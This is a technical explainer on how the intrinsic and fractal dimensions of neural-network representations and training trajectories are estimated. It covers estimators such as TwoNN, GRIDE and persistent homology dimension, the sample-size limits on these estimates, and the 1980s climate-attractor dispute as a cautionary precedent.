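# Can intrinsic dimension and fractal dimension estimates of neural networks be trusted?

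## What dimension means here and how it is estimated

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of independent directions in which the set varies locally. A point on a bent wire has three coordinates in space, but its distance along the wire is enough to locate it, so the wire's intrinsic dimension is one. Fractal dimension extends the idea to irregular sets, whose dimension need not be a whole number. Since about 2019, machine-learning researchers have estimated both quantities for neural networks and linked low values to good performance on new data.

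These estimates come from finite samples of points in spaces with thousands or millions of coordinates. Physicists made similar estimates in the 1980s, when they looked for low-dimensional chaos in measured signals such as climate records, and many of their low values did not hold up under closer inspection. In *Grassberger-Procaccia algorithm*, Grassberger (2007), who co-invented the method most of these physicists used, called "a large fraction of the relevant literature" questionable. He thought the method was so easy to program that people underestimated how easily it goes wrong.

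### Two clouds of points

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. The activations that one layer produces for one input are a representation, which is a point in a space with one dimension per activation. Many inputs give a cloud of points. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, built such clouds for five language models. They fed each model 10,000 text fragments of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and recorded each layer's 4,096 activations at the last token, because only that token carries information about the whole fragment in these models. Each layer therefore had a cloud of 10,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, and the estimated intrinsic dimension of these clouds was on the order of ten.

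The other cloud comes from training, which adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. Each setting of the weights is a point in a space with as many coordinates as there are weights, often millions, and the sequence of settings is the training trajectory. Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, used the last 200 steps of training for most of their networks and the last 1,000 for AlexNet, an image classifier. Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, trained each network until it converged, then used the next 5,000 steps. Unlike representations of separate inputs, these points are ordered in time and each lies one small step from the last, which causes a problem that chaos researchers know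 well.

### Why a low dimension was expected to help

Machine learning aims at good performance on data outside the training set. Let $\hat R(w)$ be the average error of a network with weights $w$ on its training data, and $R(w)$ its expected error on new data from the same source. The generalization gap is $|R(w)-\hat R(w)|$. In practice, researchers usually report the gap as a difference in accuracy. For example, a classifier that labels every training image and 85 per cent of new images correctly has a gap of 15 percentage points.

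Classical learning theory bounds this gap by the complexity of the model, which for simple models is roughly the number of adjustable parameters. By that standard, modern networks should generalize poorly. The networks in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) have more than 10 million parameters but were trained on 50,000 or 1.2 million images. Such networks can even fit randomly labeled images perfectly, and then they do no better than guessing on new ones. The raw parameter count therefore cannot explain why the same networks generalize when trained on correct labels, so researchers looked for a smaller, effective count.

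The number of examples needed to learn a function grows exponentially with its number of variables. At ten sample points per variable, two variables need 100 examples and twenty need $10^{20}$. According to the manifold hypothesis, real images and texts lie on or near a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space, and networks avoid this exponential growth by adapting to that surface. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) notes that the hypothesis remains debated, though many researchers think it partly explains deep learning's success. The hypothesis suggests that a layer whose representations have few dimensions has discarded irrelevant detail and kept what carries over to new cases.

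For training trajectories, the argument relies on counting weight settings. Suppose training could end at only one of $N$ settings. The larger $N$ is, the more likely it is that some setting fits the training data by luck, and the standard bound on the generalization gap grows with $\log N$. A continuous path contains infinitely many settings, but settings within a small distance $\delta$ of each other behave almost alike, so one can count balls of radius $\delta$ instead. If the path has fractal dimension $d$, the number of balls grows like $(1/\delta)^d$ and its logarithm like $d\log(1/\delta)$. The dimension then replaces the number of parameters used in the older theory. Birdal and colleagues turned this reasoning into an explicit bound, whose assumptions need separate discussion.

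### Dimension as a limit

The definitions share one idea, which Theiler (1990), in *Estimating fractal dimension*, writes as bulk growing like size raised to the power of the dimension. Double the diameter of a disc and its area goes up fourfold; do the same to a ball and its volume goes up eightfold. Taking logarithms gives

$$\text{dimension}=\lim_{\text{size}\to 0}\frac{\log \text{bulk}}{\log \text{size}},$$

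and the various dimensions differ in what they count as bulk.

A manifold is a set that looks flat under enough magnification, like the surface of a globe or a sheet of paper rolled into a spiral. Its dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within a small patch, and it is always a whole number.

Box-counting dimension also applies to sets that never look flat. Let $N_\delta$ be the largest number of non-overlapping balls of radius $\delta$ whose centres lie in the set. The dimension is the limit of $\log N_\delta/\log(1/\delta)$ as $\delta$ shrinks. Birdal and colleagues use the upper box dimension, which takes the largest limiting value in case the ratio keeps oscillating. Halving $\delta$ doubles the count for a line segment and quadruples it for a square. For the Sierpinski gasket, a triangle made of three half-size copies of itself, the count triples, so the dimension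 is $\log 3/\log 2$, about 1.58. Hausdorff's older definition allows covering pieces of unequal size. One raises the diameter of each piece to a power $s$ and adds the results, for ever finer coverings. The dimension is the value of $s$ at which the smallest achievable total drops from infinity to zero. The two definitions agree for regular sets, but Theiler remarks that Hausdorff's does not lend itself to numerical estimation.

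Both of these ignore how often the data visit each part of the set. Pointwise dimension does take account of that. Around a point $x$, let $\mu(B(x,r))$ be the probability that a random data point falls within distance $r$. The pointwise dimension at $x$ is

$$d_\mu(x)=\lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}.$$

Pointwise dimension can change from place to place. In a point cloud made of a curve next to a solid blob, it is one on the curve and three in the blob.

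Correlation dimension summarizes this in a single number. It is the exponent with which $C(r)$, the probability that two random data points are less than $r$ apart, falls as $r$ shrinks. $C(r)$ is the average of $\mu(B(x,r))$ over the data, so crowded regions contribute most to it. All these dimensions are equal for points spread evenly over a smooth surface, but they differ when the density is very uneven.

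Each definition takes a limit as a distance goes to zero, but a finite data set has a smallest gap between its $n$ points. Below that gap, every ball contains only its own centre, the number of balls needed to cover the set stays at $n$, and no pairs remain to count. Taken literally, the box dimension of any finite set is zero. An estimator therefore measures the exponent over a range of distances available in the sample, called its scale, and the user assumes that the same exponent would hold at all smaller distances. Grassberger calls this extrapolation inherently ill-posed. The usual safeguard is to look for a plateau, a range of scales over which the estimate remains stable.

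In *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) simulated 50,000 points scattered over a flat plane, with a tiny random displacement in 20 other directions. With samples of around 1,000 points, their estimate was stable at two, the dimension of the plane. In larger samples, neighbouring points were so close together that the distances between them reflected the noise, and the estimate rose. In very small samples it fell towards one, since any two points lie on a line. Collecting more data therefore changes the scale at which dimension is measured, and may move the estimate away from the dimension one wants to know.

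### Counting pairs

The oldest of the estimators in use here is the correlation sum, which Grassberger and Itamar Procaccia put forward in 1983. Given $n$ points, compute the distance between every pair and record the share of pairs closer than $r$:

$$\hat C(r)=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf 1\big[\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert<r\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. One computes $\hat C(r)$ for many values of $r$, plots $\log \hat C(r)$ against $\log r$, and measures the slope where the curve is straight. If the share of close pairs rises from 0.3 per cent at $r=0.1$ to 1.2 per cent at $r=0.2$, doubling the distance quadruples the share, so the slope is two.

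It can be hard to decide which stretch of the curve is straight. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (2004), Levina and Bickel applied the method to 481 video frames of a rotating hand and found two straight stretches on the same curve. The range of distances they would normally have used gave a dimension of 19.7, which they dismissed as clearly unreasonable. A range of larger distances gave 3.9. They could choose between the two because they had an idea of what to expect from a hand turning about one axis, but someone who runs the same procedure on a hidden layer of a network has no such guide.

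### Ratios of neighbour distances

Levina and Bickel proposed an estimator that does away with the fitted line. Take a point $x$ and let $T_j$ be the distance to its $j$-th nearest neighbour. Assume that within a small ball around $x$ the points scatter at random with constant density, in what probability theory calls a Poisson process. In $m$ dimensions the expected number of points within distance $t$ then grows like $t^m$. Fix the $k$-th neighbour at distance $T_k$. Each of the $k-1$ nearer ones lies within $t$ with probability $(t/T_k)^m$, and it follows that the quantities $\log(T_k/T_j)$ behave like draws from an exponential distribution with mean $1/m$. Average them, turn the average upside down, and the result is the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), the dimension under which the observed distances are most probable:

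$$\hat m_k=\frac{k-1}{\log(T_k/T_1)+\log(T_k/T_2)+\dots+\log(T_k/T_{k-1})}.$$

In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, so the neighbours are almost the same distance from the centre and the logarithms are small. In ten dimensions, half of the neighbours lie in the outer 7 per cent of the radius.

By Levina and Bickel's variance formula, the estimate at a single point from 20 neighbours has a standard deviation of about a quarter of the true dimension, so they averaged over all points and over every $k$ from 10 to 20. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani later objected that, in theory, the reciprocals of the estimates should be averaged and the result inverted. *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2022) recounts and adopts this correction. If two points give estimates of 5 and 20, the plain average is 12.5 and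 the corrected one is 8, so two papers that both report "the MLE" may have computed different things.

The constant-density assumption has to hold out to the $k$-th neighbour, and Facco and colleagues wanted to ask less of the data. Their estimator, TwoNN, uses only the nearest neighbour, at distance $r_1$, and the second nearest, at $r_2$. Consider the ball of radius $r_1$ around a point and the shell between $r_1$ and $r_2$. With $\omega_d$ for the volume of a unit ball in $d$ dimensions, their volumes are

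$$v_1=\omega_d\, r_1^d,\qquad v_2=\omega_d\,(r_2^d-r_1^d).$$

At constant density $v_1$ and $v_2$ are independent and follow the same exponential distribution, whose rate is the density. When one divides $v_2$ by $v_1$ the density cancels, and the ratio $R=v_2/v_1$ exceeds any value $s$ with probability $1/(1+s)$. Now let $\mu=r_2/r_1$ be the ratio of the distances. From the two volumes, $R=\mu^d-1$, and therefore

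$$P(\mu>x)=P(R>x^d-1)=x^{-d}.$$

The same result follows more quickly if we fix the distance $r_2$ to the second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius $r_2$, so the chance that it lies within $r_2/x$ of the point is the ratio of the two balls' volumes, $x^{-d}$.

The probability of a ratio no larger than $\mu$ is $F(\mu)=1-\mu^{-d}$, so $d=-\log(1-F(\mu))/\log\mu$. On a plot of $-\log(1-F)$ against $\log\mu$, the data should fall on a straight line through the origin with slope $d$. Facco and colleagues sort the observed ratios, estimate $F$ at each one as its rank divided by $n$, discard the largest 10 per cent because a few isolated points can tilt the line, and fit a line to the rest.

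Suppose five points have the ratios below. The first might have its nearest neighbour at distance 2.0 and its second at 2.2.

| Ratio $\mu$ | $\log\mu$ | $F$ = rank/5 | $-\log(1-F)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.095 | 0.2 | 0.223 |
| 1.20 | 0.182 | 0.4 | 0.511 |
| 1.35 | 0.300 | 0.6 | 0.916 |
| 1.60 | 0.470 | 0.8 | 1.609 |
| 2.10 | 0.742 | 1.0 | infinite |

The last row has to be dropped, and a line through the origin fitted to the other four points has slope 3.2. Denti and colleagues give a maximum likelihood estimator that needs no line, $(n-1)/\sum\log\mu_i$, which here is $4/1.79$, or 2.2. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) sets $F$ to one half to get a shortcut, $\log 2/\log\mu$, where $\mu$ is the median ratio. With a median of 1.35, this gives 2.3. These three legitimate estimates from the same five ratios range from 2.2 to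 3.2, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the maximum likelihood estimate runs from 0.9 to 5.7.

More points shrink that interval quickly, but it accounts only for random sampling error and presumes that the estimator's assumptions hold. Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points along a spiral in three dimensions, where a single variable fixes the position, and added noise to every coordinate. TwoNN gave 2.99, with a confidence interval from 2.91 to 3.08, although the true dimension was one. The noise spreads points in all directions, so the cloud looks three-dimensional at the distance of the second neighbour, and TwoNN's estimate is accurate at that scale.

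To look further out, Facco and colleagues thin the sample, which increases the distance between neighbours but wastes most of the data. The generalized ratios estimator of Denti and colleagues, GRIDE, keeps every point and moves to more distant neighbours. It uses the ratio $\mu=r_k/r_{k/2}$, for $k=2,4,8$ and so on. (Many papers label the same pair $k$ and $2k$.) The density cancels as before, and the ratio has the distribution

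$$f(\mu)=\frac{d\,(\mu^d-1)^{k/2-1}}{B(k/2,k/2)\;\mu^{(k-1)d+1}},\qquad \mu>1,$$

where $B$ is the beta function, a normalizing constant. For $k=2$ this is the TwoNN law again. No closed formula gives the best $d$ for larger $k$, but the likelihood has a single peak and a computer finds it at once.

Doubling the number of neighbours doubles the volume that holds them, and a volume in $d$ dimensions doubles when its radius grows by a factor of $2^{1/d}$. Ratios of the larger radius to the smaller therefore cluster around 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.07 in ten and 1.007 in a hundred. Telling 100 dimensions from 110 requires distinguishing a ratio of 1.0070 from 1.0063, so small departures from the assumptions cause large errors when the true dimension is high.

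On the noisy spiral, GRIDE gave 2.70 using the 100th and 200th neighbours, 1.56 using the 250th and 500th, and the correct value, 1.00, only with the 750th and 1,500th, when the neighbourhoods covered almost a third of the data. An analyst who stopped at 200 neighbours would have seen values near three and might well have taken them for a plateau. For their language models, Cheng and colleagues varied $k$ for every combination of model, text collection and layer, then picked a value on a plateau by eye. This is good practice by the field's standards, but every published number still depends on that judgement.

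Schulte and Rügamer show that MLE, TwoNN and GRIDE all estimate the pointwise dimension, and their argument against the published layer profiles depends on this result.

### The length of the shortest tree

Work on training trajectories mostly relies on another estimator, the persistent homology (PH) dimension. Persistent homology describes the shape of a point cloud by growing a ball around every point and recording when features appear and vanish. The version used here tracks only connected pieces. Each point starts as its own piece, and the pieces merge as the balls grow until one remains. Tan and colleagues point out that the distances at which pieces merge correspond one to one with the edges of the minimal spanning tree, the shortest network of straight links that joins all the points. One can therefore measure the tree's edges instead of computing the homology.

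The total length of that tree depends on the number of points in a telling way. Scatter $n$ points over a region of dimension $d$ and the typical distance between neighbours shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$. The tree has $n-1$ links of about that length, so the total grows like $n\cdot n^{-1/d}=n^{1-1/d}$. Along a curve the total settles at the curve's own length. In a square it doubles when the number of points quadruples. On a plot of log total length against $\log n$ the slope is $m=1-1/d$, which rearranges to

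$$d=\frac{1}{1-m}.$$

Birdal and colleagues draw random subsets of increasing size from the recorded weights and compute the tree length for each. They then fit a line to the logarithm of tree length against the logarithm of subset size, and convert its slope $m$ to a dimension. Their general formula raises each link length to a power $\alpha$ before summing and gives $d=\alpha/(1-m)$. They set $\alpha=1$ throughout, assuming that the dimension exceeds one. The estimate would be near one if the weights moved along a smooth curve during training, and higher values reflect jaggedness in the path.

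Formally, the PH dimension is the smallest power $\alpha$ for which the sum of link lengths raised to $\alpha$ stays below some fixed ceiling for every finite set of points. A theorem connects this recipe to the counting argument by showing that, for bounded sets, the PH dimension equals the upper box dimension. But the result that justifies estimating dimension from a slope is an inequality. It limits how fast the total length can grow for a given dimension, and the estimator assumes the data reach that limit. Small changes in slope also produce large changes in the estimated dimension. A slope of 0.90 means ten dimensions, 0.92 means 12.5 and 0.95 means twenty. An error in the second decimal place of the slope can therefore change the estimate by more than the difference between the two networks being compared.

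### Linear directions, and another quantity of the same name

Papers on representations often report the participation ratio alongside the intrinsic dimension. It starts from the variances $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$ of the cloud along its principal axes, the perpendicular directions that principal component analysis finds, and it equals

$$D_{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

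The participation ratio is $p$ when variance is equal along $p$ axes, and one when all the variance lies along one axis. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give $36/18=2$. The ratio measures how many straight directions share the spread of the whole cloud, which is a global and linear property, while the neighbour methods measure how the cloud fills space close to each point. Either measure can be higher than the other. A closed curve that winds evenly through fifty coordinates has intrinsic dimension one and participation ratio fifty. Levina and Bickel simulated the opposite case, a five-dimensional cloud stretched along one diagonal by correlations between its coordinates. At a correlation of 0.5 the participation ratio is 2.5, but their MLE stayed near five until the correlation was very close to one. A fall in a layer's participation ratio therefore does not necessarily mean that its intrinsic dimension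 has fallen.

The phrase "intrinsic dimension" also has a meaning in machine learning that involves no point cloud. In 2018 Li and colleagues restricted training to a randomly chosen low-dimensional slice of the weight space and asked how many dimensions the slice needs for training to succeed about as well as it does without the restriction. They called this number the intrinsic dimension of the objective landscape. Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes by a Generalized Notion of Co-dimension*, define it as the smallest dimension at which a random plane is certain to meet the set of weights that solve the problem. Their simplest example is a linear model with $D$ weights and one training example, which the model fits whenever its weights sum to one. The solutions form a flat surface of dimension $D-1$, and almost every straight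 line crosses it, so the intrinsic dimension is one, however large $D$ is. Finding this number does not involve distances between neighbours, so the sampling and scale problems of the estimators above do not affect it. A low value implies nothing about the dimension of a layer's representations or of a training trajectory.

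## The 1984 climate attractor and the limits set by sample size

Physicists in the early 1980s knew that a few simple equations can produce motion that looks random, and they wanted to find out which irregular records in nature had similarly simple origins. From almost any starting point, a system that loses energy to its surroundings settles into a limited set of states called its attractor. The attractor's dimension, rounded up, is the smallest number of variables a model would need to reproduce the system's behaviour. A handful of variables might explain the ice ages if their attractor had dimension three, but if the ice ages resulted from countless independent influences, the dimension would be too high to measure.

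Nicolis and Nicolis (1984), in *Is there a climatic attractor?*, looked for a climate attractor in data from an equatorial Pacific sediment core. The balance of oxygen isotopes in the sediment follows the amount of ice on Earth, so the core holds a record of global ice volume over about a million years. Nicolis and Nicolis interpolated the core's 184 measurements to get 500 evenly spaced values.

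Such a record gives only one number per date, while the state of the climate involves many variables. The usual remedy is delay embedding, which builds each point from several values of the same record. With embedding dimension $m$ and delay $\tau$, the point for time $t$ is

$$\big(x(t),\;x(t+\tau),\;\dots,\;x(t+(m-1)\tau)\big).$$

For example, if $m$ is three and the delay is 10,000 years, each point combines the ice volume at one date with the volumes 10,000 and 20,000 years later. Given unlimited, noise-free data and a large enough $m$, the cloud of these points has the same dimension as the attractor. Researchers therefore compute the correlation dimension for increasing values of $m$. The estimate stops rising if the system has a low-dimensional attractor, but keeps rising with $m$ if the values are random and unrelated, because such values fill the whole $m$-dimensional space.

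In the ice record, the estimated dimension stopped rising at about 3.1. Nicolis and Nicolis concluded from this that at least four variables govern long-term climate. They explain this reasoning and stand by the result in a later account, *Nonlinear dynamic systems in the geosciences*. They also estimated that forecasts lose their value after roughly 30,000 years.

Two years later, *Do climatic attractors exist?* (Grassberger, 1986) reported no sign of such an attractor in either worldwide or local climate data. The worldwide record covered the past one to two million years in 5,000-year averages, which leaves 200 to 400 values. The local record had 7,000 yearly averages, apparently from tree rings. According to Theiler, Grassberger also applied a simple version of a test that compares a record with random data that has the same mix of slow and fast fluctuations (the same spectrum).

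An average over 5,000 years covers about the same time as the gap between measurements in the 1984 core. Interpolation instead fills each gap with values on a smooth curve. It nearly tripled the number of points without adding information about the climate. Interpolated neighbours are also close together only because they are close in time, and at short distances such pairs make any set of points look one-dimensional.

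Grassberger's result removed the evidence for a climate attractor but did not prove that none exists, because a few hundred averages are a poor basis for either finding or excluding one. Later climate researchers mostly accepted his criticism. Crucifix, De Saedeleer and colleagues (2010) write in *Synchronisation on astronomical forcing* that the dimension estimates were not robust because the series was short, its dating was uncertain and its statistical properties changed over time.

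### The ceiling on a measured slope

How many points would have been enough? Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle gave a simple answer in 1992, in *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems*, by counting pairs. Suppose that $N$ points form a cloud of width $L$, and that the share of pairs closer than $r$ falls exactly as $(r/L)^d$. There are about $N^2/2$ pairs in all. To read a slope down to distance $r$, one needs at least one pair that close:

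$$\frac{N^2}{2}\left(\frac{r}{L}\right)^{d}\ge 1
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
d\le\frac{2\log_{10}N-\log_{10}2}{\log_{10}(L/r)}.$$

If the slope covers a factor of ten in distance, the denominator is one. Dropping the small term $\log_{10}2\approx 0.3$ leaves

$$d\le 2\log_{10}N.$$

The same limit is visible on the plot of $\log_{10}\hat C(r)$ against $\log_{10}r$. The curve ends at 0, where all pairs of points lie within distance $r$, and can start no lower than about $\log_{10}(2/N^2)$, where only one pair does. It can therefore rise by at most about $2\log_{10}N$, and its average slope over one decade of $r$ cannot exceed this, whatever the true dimension of the data.

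The ceiling is 5.4 for $N=500$ and 8 for $N=10{,}000$. The climate estimate of 3.1 is below both the ceiling for 500 points and the ceiling of 4.5 for the 184 points actually measured, so the inequality alone does not refute the claim.

This inequality is generous because it requires only one pair at the shortest distance. Requiring 100 pairs there, which still leaves a counting error of about 10 per cent, and restoring the small term $\log_{10}2$ together lower the ceiling by 2.3, to 3.1 for the 500 interpolated points and 2.2 for the 184 measured ones. The reported dimension equals the first limit and is well above the second. Fitting the slope over a narrower range raises the ceiling (for 184 points, a factor of three in distance raises the original ceiling from about 4.5 to about 9.5), but a line fitted over so short a range is weak evidence that the exponent would persist at smaller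 distances.

The ceiling can also make random data look like a low-dimensional attractor. The estimate for random data should keep rising with the embedding dimension. But with 500 points and a slope measured over a factor of ten in distance, it must level off at 5.4 or below, because there are too few pairs of points to support a higher value. Researchers took this levelling off as proof of a low-dimensional system.

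### Smith's requirement and the objections to it

Four years before Eckmann and Ruelle, Smith (1988), in *Intrinsic limits on dimension calculations*, had reached a much harsher conclusion by considering errors at both ends of the line. At large distances the trouble is the edge of the cloud. Take points spread evenly over a cube with sides of length one in $m$ dimensions, and let the distance between two points be their largest difference in any coordinate. Two random numbers between zero and one differ by less than $r$ with probability $2r-r^2$, so

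$$C(r)=(2r-r^2)^m,\qquad \text{slope}=m\,\frac{2-2r}{2-r}.$$

If the cube had no edges, the probability would be $2r$ and the slope would be exactly $m$. The $r^2$ term appears because a point near a face of the cube has neighbours on only one side in that direction. The slope is therefore always too low, and the error stays within 5 per cent only if $r$ is below 0.095.

At small distances the data run out. Smith placed this limit at the typical distance between nearest neighbours, which is about $N^{-1/m}$. To read the slope over a factor of four in distance, one needs neighbours as close as $0.095/4$, or $1/42$ of the cube's width. Then $N^{-1/m}\le 1/42$, which means

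$$N\ge 42^m.$$

Three dimensions require 74,000 points by this formula, and four require 3.1 million. No deep-sea core comes near either number.

The requirement is so severe because of Smith's choice of lower limit. Pair counting can use distances far shorter than the typical gap between neighbours, because a few of the $N^2/2$ pairs are exceptionally close. Theiler puts the smallest distance at about $N^{-2/m}$. Using that limit instead of Smith's reduces the required number of points to its square root, $42^{m/2}$, which for five dimensions is about 11,000 instead of 130 million. However, this lower figure is too optimistic for a reliable slope, because only a handful of pairs are separated by such short distances.

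In 1990 Nerenberg and Essex published a requirement that Koutsoyiannis (2006), in *On the quest for chaotic attractors in hydrological processes*, gives as approximately

$$N=10^{\,2+0.4m}.$$

This is 10,000 points for $m=5$ and a million for $m=10$, where Smith's formula gives about $10^{16}$. For the four variables of the climate claim it is 4,000, still more than twenty times the number of measurements in the core. Theiler's rule of thumb was that each added dimension requires about ten times as many points, but he did not give a starting value and wrote that more experience was needed.

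Koutsoyiannis found a way to derive such formulas from ordinary statistics. If successive values are independent, the chance that two delay vectors are within $r$ of each other in all $m$ coordinates is the chance for one coordinate multiplied by itself $m$ times. Counting $n$ pairs carries a relative error of about $1/\sqrt n$, so an error of 3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence takes some 4,300 pairs. Suppose the largest distance at which the slope is still accurate captures 15 per cent of the pairs in one dimension. Then $N$ must satisfy

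$$\frac{N^2}{2}\,(0.15)^m\ge 4{,}300,$$

and the solution is almost exactly the formula of Nerenberg and Essex.

The figure of 15 per cent depends on how the data are distributed. Koutsoyiannis repeated the calculation, with a permitted error of 1 per cent, for random numbers from a very lopsided distribution, in which most values are tiny and a few are huge, as with daily rainfall. The required sample was 8,350 points for one dimension, 252,000 for two and 6.9 billion for five. The last figure is fifty times what Smith's formula gives. Smith's formula is therefore too strict for evenly spread points but not for badly clustered ones. Koutsoyiannis also knew of no proof that either published formula overstates the required sample size.

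Some researchers had argued from experience that modest samples suffice. Albano, Mees and colleagues accepted in *Data Requirements for Reliable Estimation of Correlation Dimensions* (1987), published a year before Smith's paper, that some constructed attractors have fine structure that no finite sample resolves. They held that real physical and biological systems are not always like this, and that comparatively small data sets can then give reliable dimensions. They were right that the requirement depends on the attractor, on how the points are distributed over it and on the precision of the data. But nobody knows the true dimension of most natural systems, so experience with them can show that estimates are repeatable and cannot show that they are correct.

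The table compares the highest dimension that each rule permits. The pair-counting column assumes a slope over a factor of ten, and the other two columns come from solving the formulas above for the dimension.

| Points | Pair counting | Nerenberg and Essex | Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| 184 (measured in the climate core) | 4.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 500 (after interpolation) | 5.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 5 | 2.5 |
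| 10 million | 14 | 12.5 | 4.3 |

The rules disagree by a factor of three even at ten million points. The disagreement matters little for the climate claim, because the core has too few data points to support a dimension of 3.1 under either requirement that allows for statistical or edge errors.

Weber, Talkner and colleagues, in *Search for finite dimensional attractors in atmospheric turbulence*, called the published sample-size limits contradictory and sidestepped them. Other groups had meanwhile reported attractors for weather and wind with dimensions from about 3 to 8. Weber and colleagues recorded the wind above a building in Switzerland 21 times a second for several days, which gave them about ten million values in each of four series. The estimated dimension never levelled off, up to an embedding dimension of 12. It fell short of the embedding dimension by about the same amount as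 it did for random series of the same length and precision, as one would expect if the data were random but finite. The researchers could rule out an attractor of dimension below six. They had four orders of magnitude more data than the climate core provided, but wind over a few days is a different system from ice over a million years.

Many researchers ignored all these limits. The hydrological studies that Koutsoyiannis surveyed commonly used series of one thousand to several thousand values, and some used embedding dimensions up to 40. Even the milder formula would require $10^{18}$ points for an embedding dimension of 40.

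### Distant nearest neighbours

The ceiling of $2\log_{10}N$ does not apply to TwoNN, GRIDE and the maximum likelihood estimate, which neural-network researchers mostly use, because these estimators do not fit a line over a factor of ten in distance. TwoNN compares the distances to the first and second neighbours, which in twenty dimensions typically differ by a factor of $2^{1/20}$, or 1.035. Replacing ten with that factor in the pair-counting inequality raises the ceiling for 10,000 points from 8 to about 500. A sample of 10,000 representations therefore does not rule out a TwoNN estimate of 20, though it would rule out a correlation slope of 20 over a factor of ten. The random sampling error of that TwoNN estimate is about 0.2.

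The shortage of points affects these estimators through the assumption that density is constant out to the neighbours they use. Imagine the cloud as a cube of width one in $d$ dimensions and divide its volume equally among $N$ points. Each point gets a small cube of volume $1/N$, with sides of length

$$N^{-1/d},$$

and this is roughly how far away the nearest neighbour is. For $N=10{,}000$ and $d=20$ it comes to $10^{-4/20}=10^{-0.2}$, or 63 per cent of the width of the whole cloud. The "local" neighbourhood then stretches most of the way across the data. The table gives the same distance for other cases, as a percentage of the cloud's width.

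| Dimension | 1,000 points | 10,000 points | 1,000,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 25 | 16 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 50 | 40 | 25 |
| 20 | 71 | 63 | 50 |
| 50 | 87 | 83 | 76 |

Collecting more data helps very little when the dimension is high. In twenty dimensions, halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes $2^{20}$ (about a million) times as many points. Reducing that distance to 10 per cent of the width of the data takes $10^{20}$ points. Cheng and colleagues reported a dimension of about ten for their language models. At that dimension, nearest neighbours among 10,000 text fragments are about 40 per cent of the width apart.

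Over such distances the density is unlikely to be constant, and curvature and edges both distort the count. The formula for the cube shows roughly how large the edge effect is. With 10,000 points in twenty dimensions, each point has on average one neighbour within a distance of 0.39, measured by the largest coordinate difference. The slope of the pair count at that distance is about 15, a quarter below the true value of 20. Neighbour-ratio estimators use the growth of the count at much the same distance, so they should also underestimate the dimension. Curvature can instead raise the estimate, because a bent sheet that folds back on itself brings in neighbours from directions outside the sheet.

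A plateau is also a weaker safeguard in high dimension. In two dimensions, thinning a sample from 10,000 points to 1,000 increases the typical neighbour distance from 1 to 3.2 per cent of the width. In twenty dimensions, the same thinning increases it from 63 to 71 per cent. With GRIDE, the distance grows as the $d$-th root of the neighbour's rank, so the 512th neighbour is about 23 times as far away as the first in two dimensions but 1.4 times as far in twenty. An estimate that stays constant from the first neighbour to the 512th is therefore good evidence of a stable dimension when that dimension is two, but weaker evidence when it is twenty, because all the neighbours are at nearly the same distance.

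## Random signals that appear low-dimensional

A random signal can produce a falsely low dimension estimate even when the record is very long. For white noise, in which each value is independent of the others, the estimate keeps rising with the embedding dimension $m$. But most measured signals have some memory (today's temperature is close to yesterday's), and the estimate for a random signal with memory can level off at a small value.

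The power spectrum describes this memory. Any record is a sum of waves of different frequencies $f$, and the spectrum gives the strength of each. White noise has the same power at every frequency, and random signals with other spectra are coloured noise. In one common kind, power is proportional to $1/f^\alpha$, so slow fluctuations dominate, and the signal looks smoother as $\alpha$ increases. A random walk, which adds an independent random step each time, has $\alpha=2$.

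Provenzale and Osborne (1989), in *Finite correlation dimension for stochastic systems with power-law spectra*, built such signals by adding up waves with strengths set by the spectrum and random starting positions, or phases. No small set of variables governs a signal made this way. Its correlation dimension nevertheless levelled off at

$$D=\frac{2}{\alpha-1}\qquad\text{for }1<\alpha<3,$$

and longer records did not change the value. The formula gives 4 for $\alpha=1.5$ and 2 for a random walk. A spectrum with $\alpha$ near 1.65 would produce the 3.1 of the climate core without any attractor.

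### The roughness of a path

Theiler (1991), in *Some comments on the correlation dimension of 1/f^α noise*, explained where the number comes from. If a point moves through $m$ dimensions, with an independent copy of the noise in each coordinate, its typical distance from the start after $T$ steps is proportional to $T^H$, with $H=(\alpha-1)/2$. For a random walk $H$ is one half, so a point that typically gets 10 units away in 100 steps takes 400 steps to get 20 units away.

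If the path never returns near a given point, the only other points within distance $r$ of it are those visited shortly before or after, and their number grows like $r^{1/H}$. For a random walk, doubling $r$ quadruples the count, so the slope on a log-log plot is two. In general the slope is $1/H=2/(\alpha-1)$, the formula above.

On an attractor, most close pairs arise because the system returns to the same neighbourhood many times. The number of returns within distance $r$ depends on how the attractor fills the space, and only these returns carry information about the number of active variables. Theiler's example is the Lorenz system, three equations with a chaotic attractor of dimension slightly above two. Half a cycle of its motion gives a dimension estimate of one, however many points the record contains, because half a cycle is a piece of smooth curve.

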